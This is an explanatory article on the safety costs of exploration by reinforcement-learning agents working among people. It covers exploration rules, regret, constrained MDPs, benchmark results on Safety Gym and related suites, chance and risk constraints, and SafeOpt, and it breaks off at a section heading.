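# Safety Costs of Exploratory Actions by Learning Agents Operating Among Humans

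## Why learning agents try uncertain actions and what this costs people nearby

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Nobody knows at the start which policy that is, so the agent has to gather evidence, partly by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. When it works around people, some of those trials can injure, mistreat or inconvenience someone. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping harm within a stated limit, both during and after learning.

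A home-assistance robot might carry drinks, clear tables and help an older man out of his armchair, earning a reward of 1 when it finishes a job and 0 when it does not. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring for a fleet of 16 real two-armed robots. They improved one shared policy while working at eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their successes and failures, and success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards. In private homes, by contrast, startups are only now beginning to test humanoid robots, and experts expect wider adoption to take years, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

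### Exploration and exploitation

Suppose the robot knows one way to grip a full mug, and that grip works nine times in ten. Using it again is exploitation, which means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. The robot could also try a grip it has never used, which might work every time or might tip hot tea into the man's lap. Trying the new grip is exploration, which means choosing an action partly to learn what it does. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that only exploits can get stuck with mediocre behaviour, and one that explores too much wastes time or behaves unsafely.

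Four rules for choosing the trials recur throughout the field.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest exploration method. With probability 1 − ε the robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. The size of the gap between the estimates doesn't affect these probabilities. In Murphy's example with two actions and ε = 0.1, the robot has a 5% chance of taking the lower-rated action whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Designers often reduce ε as learning goes on. One variant repeats the random action for several steps in a row, because an agent that changes course at every step makes little progress.

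Softmax sampling, also called Boltzmann exploration, does take the gap into account. If R(a) is the estimated reward of action a, the robot picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(R(a)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b)/τ), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The temperature τ controls how widely the agent spreads its choices. At τ = 1, the agent picks the action with the lower estimate 45% of the time when the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9, 12% of the time when they are 6 and 4, and almost never when they are 9 and 1. Many designers derive the same rule from entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. For a single choice, the softmax formula gives the policy that maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy.

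Upper confidence bounds replace chance with optimism. The robot adds a bonus to each estimate that is large for actions it has seldom tried, then takes the action with the highest total. A standard form is

score(a) = average reward of a + c/√N(a),

where N(a) counts past trials of a, and c sets the strength of the optimism. With c = 1, a grip that has averaged 0.8 over 100 trials scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A grip that has averaged 0.5 over four trials scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the robot uses the worse-looking grip. An action with no trials at all has an unlimited bonus, and the robot will try every such action at least once.

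*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces the method to 1933, when Thompson proposed it for allocating treatments to patients in medical trials. The aim was to do well by the patients while learning which treatment was best. The agent keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. The probability that it picks an action therefore equals the probability it assigns to that action being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), describes the balance as one between immediate performance and investment in information. This balance can shift quickly. Suppose the robot knows that its familiar grip on the mug succeeds 90% of the time, and starts out treating every success rate for the new grip as equally likely. It then tries the new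 grip with probability 10%. One spill would cut that to 1%, and one success would raise it to 19%.

Under these rules, danger affects an agent's choices only by lowering the estimated reward. Unless a designer has supplied some prior knowledge, the estimate falls only after something has gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) criticized this early, saying that random choice and optimism about untried actions "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". The paper added that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that follows a coherent bad plan for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

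### Regret, and what it hides

Theorists judge exploration rules mostly by regret, the gap between what the agent earned while learning and what a chosen comparison policy, usually the best one, would have earned. Over T decisions,

Regret(T) = Σ (reward of the best action at step t − reward of the action taken at step t).

By the usual standard, a good rule has regret that grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the average regret per decision shrinks toward zero. This standard is mostly adequate for choosing advertisements, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that it permits any number of mistakes of any severity, provided the average goes to zero.

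In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 365,000 decisions in a year, and its designers score each success as 1 point and each scald as minus 1,000. Five scalds in the year add about 0.014 points of regret per decision, so a manager looking only at the average would see a robot within 1.4% of perfect. If the scalds then stop, the average regret keeps falling for as long as the robot runs.

Averages conceal trouble in another way too. Theorists usually bound expected regret, which is an average over many imagined runs of the same learning process, and a rule can do well on that measure while a few runs go very badly. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) treats these rare, severe failures as the thing to control in safety-critical settings. (A bandit is the simplest learning problem, a repeated choice among actions that leave no lasting mark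 on the world.)

When harm is irreversible, the total chance of it matters more than the average chance per step. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Over 999 steps the average chance per step is about 0.65%, and it keeps shrinking with more steps. But the chance of getting through all 999 steps unharmed is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 999/1,000, or 1 in 1,000. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues require the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero. Most regret theorems avoid the issue by assuming that no single loss is too large. Without that assumption, one incautious first trial can make expected regret infinite, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) proved in *Learning When Not to Learn*.

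### An illustrative year with a home robot

Suppose a home robot makes 1,000 decisions a day using epsilon-greedy with ε = 1%, so about ten of them are random. For each random decision, it picks among ten actions, one of which is dangerous, so it takes about one dangerous action a day. If each dangerous action has a 1% chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%, and the expected number of injuries is between three and four.

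On an average day, 1 decision in 1,000 is dangerous, and weeks can pass without an injury, so the daily record would not look alarming.

Lowering the exploration rate helps, but cutting ε tenfold, to 0.1%, still leaves about a 31% chance of at least one injury in the year. Letting ε fall over time works better. If ε is 1% divided by the day number, so 0.5% on the second day and 0.33% on the third, the robot takes only six or seven dangerous actions in the year, and the chance of injury drops to about 6%. But it takes nearly half of those actions in the first ten days, so the people around the robot when it is new bear much of the danger.

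Few people would build a robot that chooses uniformly among everything its arm can do. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* started from human demonstrations and corrections, and a trained policy chose their actions. A designer would also remove the dangerous action if they could identify it, but this is hard because an action that is harmless in most rooms can be dangerous in another. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. In most rooms, moving the lamp would be one of the nine harmless actions, but here the arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still drag it off the table.

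### Safety cost and the people at risk

In the scald example, each scald subtracted 1,000 points from the agent's reward. This is a poor arrangement because about a thousand successful errands make up for one scald, so an agent could rationally accept the scald to get the errands done. Researchers often record the harm or danger an action causes as a separate number, called a safety cost, instead of subtracting it from reward. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) accept poor performance while an agent learns, but not unsafe behaviour. They give their agent one function for reward and another for cost, and require the expected cost to stay under a budget in every episode of training.

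*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the agent maximise the outcome minus β times a harm rate, where β sets how many units of outcome make up for one unit of harm. The harm rate compares an action with a reference action, so it catches harms that an average would miss. For example, harsh discipline at a school might raise results overall but cause some pupils to fail who would otherwise have passed. The weakness is that somebody has to choose β, and whatever value they choose, a large enough benefit will outweigh the penalty.

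We also can't tell from a single number who was harmed. The table sorts harms by who is at risk and whether anyone can repair the damage, with illustrative examples.

| Person at risk | Harm that someone can repair | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| User, whom the agent serves | A ruined dinner, a broken mug | A fall that leaves the man unable to walk |
| Bystander, within reach of the agent but not its user | A bruise, a fright | A visiting child who loses the sight of an eye |
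| Patient, whose treatment the agent chooses | A day of nausea from a poor dose | Death from a drug the patient could not tolerate |
| Third party, away from the scene | Water damage in the flat below | Death in a fire that spreads next door |

These people differ in what they know about the risk and what they can do about it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movement, stresses that household robots work close to people with no technical training, some of them vulnerable. A user can switch the robot off, but a toddler on the floor cannot, and the neighbour downstairs may not know there is a robot. Tsai and colleagues count harm to people, animals, property and the robot, in keeping with ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots. They exclude privacy and wider social harms unless these lead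 to physical harm. That boundary seems sensible for a robot arm but is too narrow for learning agents in general. Plaut and colleagues, for example, include serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing among irreparable harms.

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo, such as death or permanent injury. It falls outside the usual justification for exploration, which is that the agent learns from a bad trial and makes up the loss. As Liaw and Plaut point out, a self-driving car cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Even repairable harm needs someone to repair it. The 96-robot fleet had operators to reset the scene. At home, as Tsai and colleagues note, finishing, cancelling or switching a task does not undo its effects, and a robot that abandons an errand may still be holding a full cup.

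### Harm that exploration does not cause

Learning agents also hurt people for reasons other than exploration, and the remedies differ. In the earlier example of the lamp and the pitcher, the pitcher could have broken for several reasons.

The robot may have been exploring. It had a slow, reliable way to lift the lamp, but it tried a quick sideways pull to see whether that worked too. If its exploration rate had been zero, it would have used the reliable method and the pitcher would not have broken.

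The robot may instead have broken the pitcher because its reward was wrong. In that case, the designers rewarded it only for the lamp's position. The robot's model predicted that a quick pull would make the pitcher fall, but the quick pull saved two seconds and the reward did not account for the pitcher. More practice would not help, since an agent with perfect knowledge of the room would still break the pitcher.

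Alternatively, the robot may not have been learning at all. Its makers may have fixed its policy months before, after training it in homes where lamp cords ran straight to the wall, so it made its usual movement in a room where that movement didn't work. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distributional shift. Failures in unfamiliar surroundings are still common. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The other 44% were incomplete jobs, not injuries, so the figure measures unreliability and is little evidence of danger.

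This way of dividing the subject owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues, from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence and toward problems that researchers could run experiments on. The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer might write down the wrong objective, or have a good objective that is impractical to check often. The agent might also have the right objective but act badly because its data or model is inadequate, and the paper puts safe exploration and distributional shift in this third category. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

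"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems, but raises the concern that the usual solution at the time would not scale. Engineers hard-coded responses to the dangers they foresaw. A learning helicopter, for instance, would switch to a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they cannot do for a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission. The alternatives the paper reviews include objectives that penalise rare disasters, learning from demonstrations, practice in simulators, confining trials to regions where even the worst action is recoverable, and checking risky actions with a trusted policy or a person first. Most later work follows one of these approaches.

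Real accidents do not always fit a single category. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real-world cases and looked for aspects of each case that existing frameworks had not adequately addressed. Exploration and unfamiliarity are especially hard to separate. An exploratory action can put the robot in a situation its training never covered, where its non-exploratory choices also become unreliable, so turning exploration off at that point would not make the robot safe.

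### The cost of never exploring

An agent that never explores keeps its initial policy, which may be more dangerous than the alternatives. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the robot helps the man out of his chair twice a day with a hold that bruises him once in 200 lifts, or three to four times a year. A different hold would bruise him once in 2,000 lifts, or about once every three years. A robot that only exploits what it knows will keep using the first hold indefinitely, and because nobody sees the alternative, nobody will attribute the extra bruises to the robot's caution. The robot wouldn't learn about the second hold by standing still, either. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that may decline to act without penalty, but each time it declines, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted.

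Too little exploration also causes some of the very bad runs that are hidden in average regret. According to *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021), a huge regret most often occurs when the best action does poorly by chance in its first few trials. The algorithm then seldom takes that action, so it gets little of the evidence that would correct the mistake. More exploration makes such runs rarer. When the algorithm's assumptions about rewards hold, multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the probability of a regret larger than x fall roughly as x to the power −(1 + b). With b = 1, which doubles the exploration, each doubling of x cuts the probability to about a quarter, compared with about half without the added exploration.

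The extra trials that help keep the robot from settling on a worse hold are also extra trials on the arms of the man in the armchair, and the theorem accounts for bruises only if the reward penalizes them. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on how bad the worst one could be and whether the robot could learn the same thing some other way. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the second consideration with the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer.

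## Learning under a limit on expected harm

Once designers record harm as a number separate from reward, they have to decide how much of it the agent may cause. Most research on safe exploration answers with a budget. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the agent maximises reward while its expected safety cost stays under that budget. The task is to find the policy π that

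maximises E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the action, r the reward, c the safety cost and d the budget. The sums run over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to reset. E is the average over the randomness in the starting situation, the agent's choices and how the surroundings respond. Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later events count for less.

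Suppose an episode is one day of a home robot's work, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which its arm moves too fast near a person. A limit of d = 25 allows an average of 25 such steps a day. The robot would also meet this limit if it took 250 such steps on one day in ten and none on the other nine.

A limit on expected harm is easier to set than a penalty for harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. When they subtracted 1 point of reward per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs. When they subtracted 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. Nobody could have worked out the right penalty beforehand from the desired level of safety. This is the main argument for constraints in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement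 Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019). Critics point out that somebody still has to write the cost function, and one that omits hot tea will not limit scalds. Ray and colleagues accept this, but expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

### Primal-dual learning

If a computer has a complete model of a small CMDP, it can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. A learning agent has no such model. The usual substitute is the primal-dual method, also called the Lagrangian method, which treats the penalty as a price and adjusts it during learning. The agent maximises

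reward − λ × (safety cost − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the current price of a unit of safety cost. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

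Take d = 25, η = 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at zero.

| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | +20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.55 |

The agent exceeds its limit on expected harm in three rounds before it complies. These violations are part of how the method works, because the penalty on harm starts at zero and rises only when the agent exceeds the limit.

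The table also shows why costs tend to oscillate. Until the multiplier reaches zero, it equals η times the running total of the third column, here 0.01 × 55 = 0.55. If the cost stayed at 20, the multiplier would fall by 0.05 a round and reach zero after eleven more rounds. At some point before then, it would become too small to restrain the agent, and the cost would rise again.

Starting with a high penalty doesn't solve the problem. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on their simplest robots, which then kept to the limit but could earn much less reward. The penalty also has to adjust as the agent learns new behavior. Their four-legged robot roughly respected its limit under the primal-dual method until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost spiked.

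A later variant, the PID Lagrangian method, borrows from industrial control. It also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, which damps the swings. But it needs tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), changing one constant from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate on a simulated pushing task from 51% to 99.8%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing any Lagrangian method with a hard safety filter, such as a shield that checks each action before the robot takes it.

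### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the limit, not just the last one. At each update, their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), considers only policies close to the current one, meaning that the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. It predicts the reward and harm of each from recent experience and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted harm is within the limit. It doesn't carry a penalty weight for harm over from one update to the next.

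The prediction can be wrong because it relies on situations that the old policy visited, and the new policy may visit others. The paper bounds the error:

cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all situations, from letting the new policy choose a single action and then going back to the old policy.

The bound is valid but weak. With the illustrative values δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140, so a policy with a budget of 25 could have a cost of 165. If no single step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy, so the bound adds no information. Reducing the second term to 5 would require a δ nearly 800 times smaller, and the agent would learn very slowly.

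The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly and that some nearby policy is predicted to meet the budget. The practical version uses approximations and estimates from samples. When its current policy exceeds the budget and it can find no nearby policy that complies, it makes a recovery update that ignores reward and only lowers the cost. The bound applies to expected cost, so it does not limit how bad a particular episode might be.

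In the 2017 experiments, CPO did much better than its guarantee. Simulated robots ran in circles inside a safe zone or gathered apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit, while the primal-dual method often overshot or undershot it. Most of these runs had an extra margin of safety because the researchers added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

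### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. OpenAI described the goal as algorithms that are safe even while they learn, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

Ray and colleagues built the environments from three robots (a simple point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each combination comes with no hazards, some hazards or many, which gives 18 environments with hazards. The hazards include forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout before every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe contact or entry counts as 1 unit of harm, and the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode.

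Earlier comparisons often relied on inspecting learning curves. Ray and colleagues added the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The table gives their averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard learning method with no safety limit, scores 1. TRPO is another standard method.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over all training |
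|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment, contradicting the 2017 result, although Achiam co-wrote both papers. The new environments were harder, and this version of CPO lacked the extra margin. The primal-dual methods ended up close to the budget but gave up most of the reward, and over all of training they still incurred about a quarter of the cost of an agent with no limit. On the Doggo environments, PPO with a multiplier incurred 22% of the unlimited agent's cost and earned essentially no reward.

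Even with perfect compliance, the point and car robots could have taken 250,000 unsafe steps during training, at 25 per episode over 10,000 episodes (10 million steps in total). Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, but a robot could not learn this way in someone's kitchen. Ray and colleagues considered this problem fundamental to standard methods that keep no model of the world and no store of past experience, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

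### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Final policies have improved a good deal. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a method that violated its constraint in under 0.5% of episodes on two goal-reaching tasks, one with the Doggo robot, and achieved close to the best reward of any method tested. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym.

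*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering seven safe learning methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and a final policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. PPO with a multiplier was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty gradually, was safe in 17 and earned the highest reward of any safe policy in eight. Agents that learned from camera images, as a home robot would, did worse on both reward and safety.

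Four of the methods also had their costs tracked throughout training on the easiest level. P3O had the best average learning efficiency and also the highest accumulated violation on every task but one. On a task where a humanoid must walk without breaking a speed limit, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget itself. All four methods satisfied that limit by the end of training, but three had broken it earlier and the fourth barely learned to walk. On two navigation tasks, every method went noticeably over budget because the agent had to discover which behaviours were unsafe before it could avoid them.

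Older results call for some caution because, in the same study, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three training runs per method, the number Ray and colleagues had used. The gap between CPO and the primal-dual methods in 2019 is probably too large to be noise, and newer work supports this. In *SteinGate* (2026), standard CPO again spent much of training near or above the limit on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and the primal-dual methods frequently exceeded it. The paper's own method, which accounts for the worst outcomes as well as the average, followed the limit closely.

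In simulation, current methods can often learn a policy that keeps average harm within a set limit, but most of them exceed that limit during training.

### Guarantees during learning

Theorists have tried to prove limits on the violations that occur during learning, and what those limits guarantee depends on how the violations are added up. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two totals. Soft violation lets episodes under budget cancel episodes over budget, while hard violation counts only the excesses. After the four rounds in the worked example, the soft total is 55 and the hard total is 60. Eleven more rounds at a cost of 20 would bring the soft total down to zero and leave the hard total at 60. The hard total is the better measure of harm to people, since a harmless episode does not undo an earlier injury.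 Under a budget of 25, an agent that alternates between costs of 50 and 0 has almost no soft violation however long it runs, but its hard violation grows without limit.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove that an agent that never resets can keep its total violation to roughly the square root of the number of steps, when steps below the limit are allowed to offset steps above it in the total. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,000 units over a million steps. The average violation per step goes to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing, a weakness shared with average regret. The proof requires Slater's condition, that some policy stays below the limit by a margin. The agent must know the size of this margin but not which policy achieves it.

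Some theorems guarantee zero violation, but not necessarily for every policy the algorithm runs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, returns a near-optimal policy with no violation. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, and the policies run during learning may have broken the limit. The number of episodes needed grows with 1/ζ², where ζ measures the room to spare under the limit, so halving that room quadruples the number of episodes.

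Zero violation from the first episode also requires a policy known to be safe, because the agent starts with no data and any other policy it runs might break the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore assumes such a policy. The agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety, judging each policy by the worst safety consistent with the data so far. Early on, there is so little data that every policy may fail this test, in which case the agent runs the known safe policy. Wendl and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for continuous control, also starting from a safe policy.

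This assumption seems hard to avoid. Zhou and colleagues compare earlier theorems, and every one that guarantees zero hard violation assumes that the agent knows some safe actions in advance. Without that knowledge, the bounds on hard violation grow with the square root of the number of episodes. For the policies their own algorithm would recommend, the bound after 10,000 episodes is on the order of 100, again ignoring constants. Exploration raises the bound to about 3,200 for the policies the algorithm actually executes, which include random trial actions and are the ones that people near the robot encounter.

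*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that strong guarantees for safe learning are available when an agent can list all its situations in a table, but that the methods providing them do not extend well to continuous problems such as moving a robot arm through a room.

### Severe harm within an acceptable average

The main objection to the CMDP is that a limit on average harm permits severe harm to one person. Suppose a company puts robots in 1,000 homes, counts a bruise as 1 and a permanent injury as 500, and sets a yearly budget of 1 per home. Under one policy, the robots cause one bruise in every home each year. Under another, they cause no bruises but permanently injure two people a year. Both policies average 1 per home, so both comply, and if the second earns slightly more reward, it is the correct solution to the CMDP.

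If the company counted an injury as 5,000, the second policy would average 10 and fail, but a policy that permanently injures someone in one home in 5,000 would still pass. Any finite cost permits some rate of injury, equal to the budget divided by that cost. Every product has some rate of injury, and a defender of the limit could fairly say that it is better to state it. But an expected-cost limit does not state it, because a reader who sees only "average cost at most 1" can't tell whether the harm is bruises or broken hips.

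Researchers have proposed several stricter limits. A chance constraint restricts how often an episode may go over budget:

P(total cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

(This δ is a permitted probability, unrelated to the δ in CPO.) With a limit of 10 per home and δ = 0.001, the policy that injures people in two homes out of 1,000 fails, since 0.2% of homes exceed the limit. A policy that injures someone in one home out of 1,000 passes, and would still pass if the injury were a death, because the constraint does not depend on how far the cost exceeds the limit.

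Chance constraints are harder to work with than constraints on averages because the agent can't judge an action without knowing how much of the budget it has already used. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, therefore track the remaining budget. For each situation, remaining budget and time, their algorithm uses the worst model of the world that fits the data to calculate an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget. The policy it returns satisfies the constraint with high probability. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm of this type can improve on that rate.

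However, the method requires a generative model, meaning that the learner can sample the result of any action in any situation any number of times. It draws the same number of samples for every action, including those that would injure someone. This is fine in a simulator, but it doesn't address how to limit harm while learning among people.

Risk measures take severity into account. The most common is conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst fraction of outcomes. In the original example, with an injury counted as 500, the worst 1% is ten homes. Under the injuring policy, two of these homes have a harm of 500 and eight have none, so the measure is 100. Under the bruising policy it is 1. A limit of 10 would therefore rule out the injuring policy and allow the bruising one. Counting an injury as 5,000 would raise the injuring policy's measure to 1,000. The measure is hard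 to estimate because it depends on few outcomes. After 200 episodes, the worst 1% is only two episodes. An agent that learns about severe harm only from experience can't estimate the measure well until people have suffered that harm.

A per-state limit applies to each situation separately, so a robot cannot make up for recklessness near a toddler by being careful in an empty room. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) works backward from the end of the episode to find the situations in which a safe action exists, and allows only policies that stay within them. For example, a robot should not pick up a full pot if every way of putting it down passes over a child. But the agent does not initially know the costs or effects of its actions, and the paper measures performance partly by the violations that accumulate while it learns them. A limit on expected cost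 in each situation can also allow a very small chance of severe harm.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for setting the budget to zero because robots working near people must avoid collisions entirely. A zero budget removes the objection in principle, but current methods are far from meeting it. On the hardest version of a task where a simulated point robot drives to a goal, their method had no violations in 68% of episodes. CPO had none in 86%, but mostly because it didn't do the task, and its average reward was negative. PPO with a multiplier had none in 47%. A zero budget is awkward for primal-dual methods because the measured cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can only rise. Wagner and colleagues don't address safety during training and assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting.

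Another method is meant to keep every episode within a positive budget by showing the agent how much budget is left and treating any excess as infinitely bad. Tomilin and colleagues included a version of it among the seven methods they tested. It met even the ordinary average budget in only six of the 24 combinations, the fewest of the seven.

The objection therefore succeeds against the standard CMDP, and the stricter limits answer parts of it but need much more data or greatly reduce reward. A less demanding partial remedy, seldom used in experiments, is to give the user and each bystander a separate cost function with its own budget, since a CMDP can have any number of them. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues added them into a single constraint for their experiments. Separate budgets would stop a robot from offsetting danger to a child with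 extra care around the man in the armchair. Each budget would still limit only average harm, and designers could set one only for people they had thought of, which might not include the neighbour downstairs.

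## Starting from behaviour known to be safe

Theorems that rule out violations from the first episode onward assume that the agent already knows something safe to do. One family of methods builds on this assumption by starting the agent with a few actions, or one cautious policy, that its designers trust. The agent tries a new action or policy only when its data, combined with an assumption about how the world behaves, imply that it is also safe. Each trial adds data, which may justify a slightly larger step next time.

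Suppose a home robot can lift a man out of his armchair at a range of speeds, and a physiotherapist has approved one slow speed. The robot could try a slightly faster speed, measure how steady he is on his feet, and use the result to decide whether to increase the speed again. This protects him only if the robot can use the results from speeds it has tried to predict how steady he will be at a new one.

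### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that applies the idea to bandit problems. Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), which the agent can measure only with noise. Every setting the agent tries must have a true score of at least h, the safety threshold. The agent starts from a seed set of settings that meet this threshold.

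SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This is a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is smaller near settings the agent has already tried. The algorithm then computes a confidence interval,

μ(x) ± β σ(x),

where a larger β makes the interval wider. The lower end of the interval, ℓ(x), serves as a cautious estimate of the score.

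The algorithm also needs a smoothness constant L, known as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change. The scores of two settings can differ by at most L times the distance between them. SafeOpt accepts an untried setting x′ if some setting x that it has already accepted satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the cautious estimate of the score at the approved lifting speed is 2 points above the threshold, and L = 4. The score is then assumed to fall by at most 4 points per unit of speed, so the robot may go 2/4 = 0.5 units faster. But if the true constant is 8, the score could fall by 4 points over that step and end 2 points below the threshold, and the largest safe step would have been 0.25. More measurements at the approved speed would not reveal the error, because they contain no information about how quickly the score drops at higher speeds.

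SafeOpt considers accepted settings that might be the best and those that might allow the agent to accept new ones. Of these, it tries the setting with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the accepted setting with the highest upper estimate. On simulated functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it did not try poor settings at the edge of the safe region that had better ones beyond them.

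They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries meets the threshold, and after a finite number of trials it identifies a setting within ε of the best one it can reach safely. So if a fast lift would suit the man best but the speeds in between would make him fall, SafeOpt will never find the fast lift.

The original tests used two existing datasets, one of film ratings and one of muscle responses to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard optimistic algorithm soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) then used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a flying robot, starting from settings that were already safe.

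### Confidence intervals in practice

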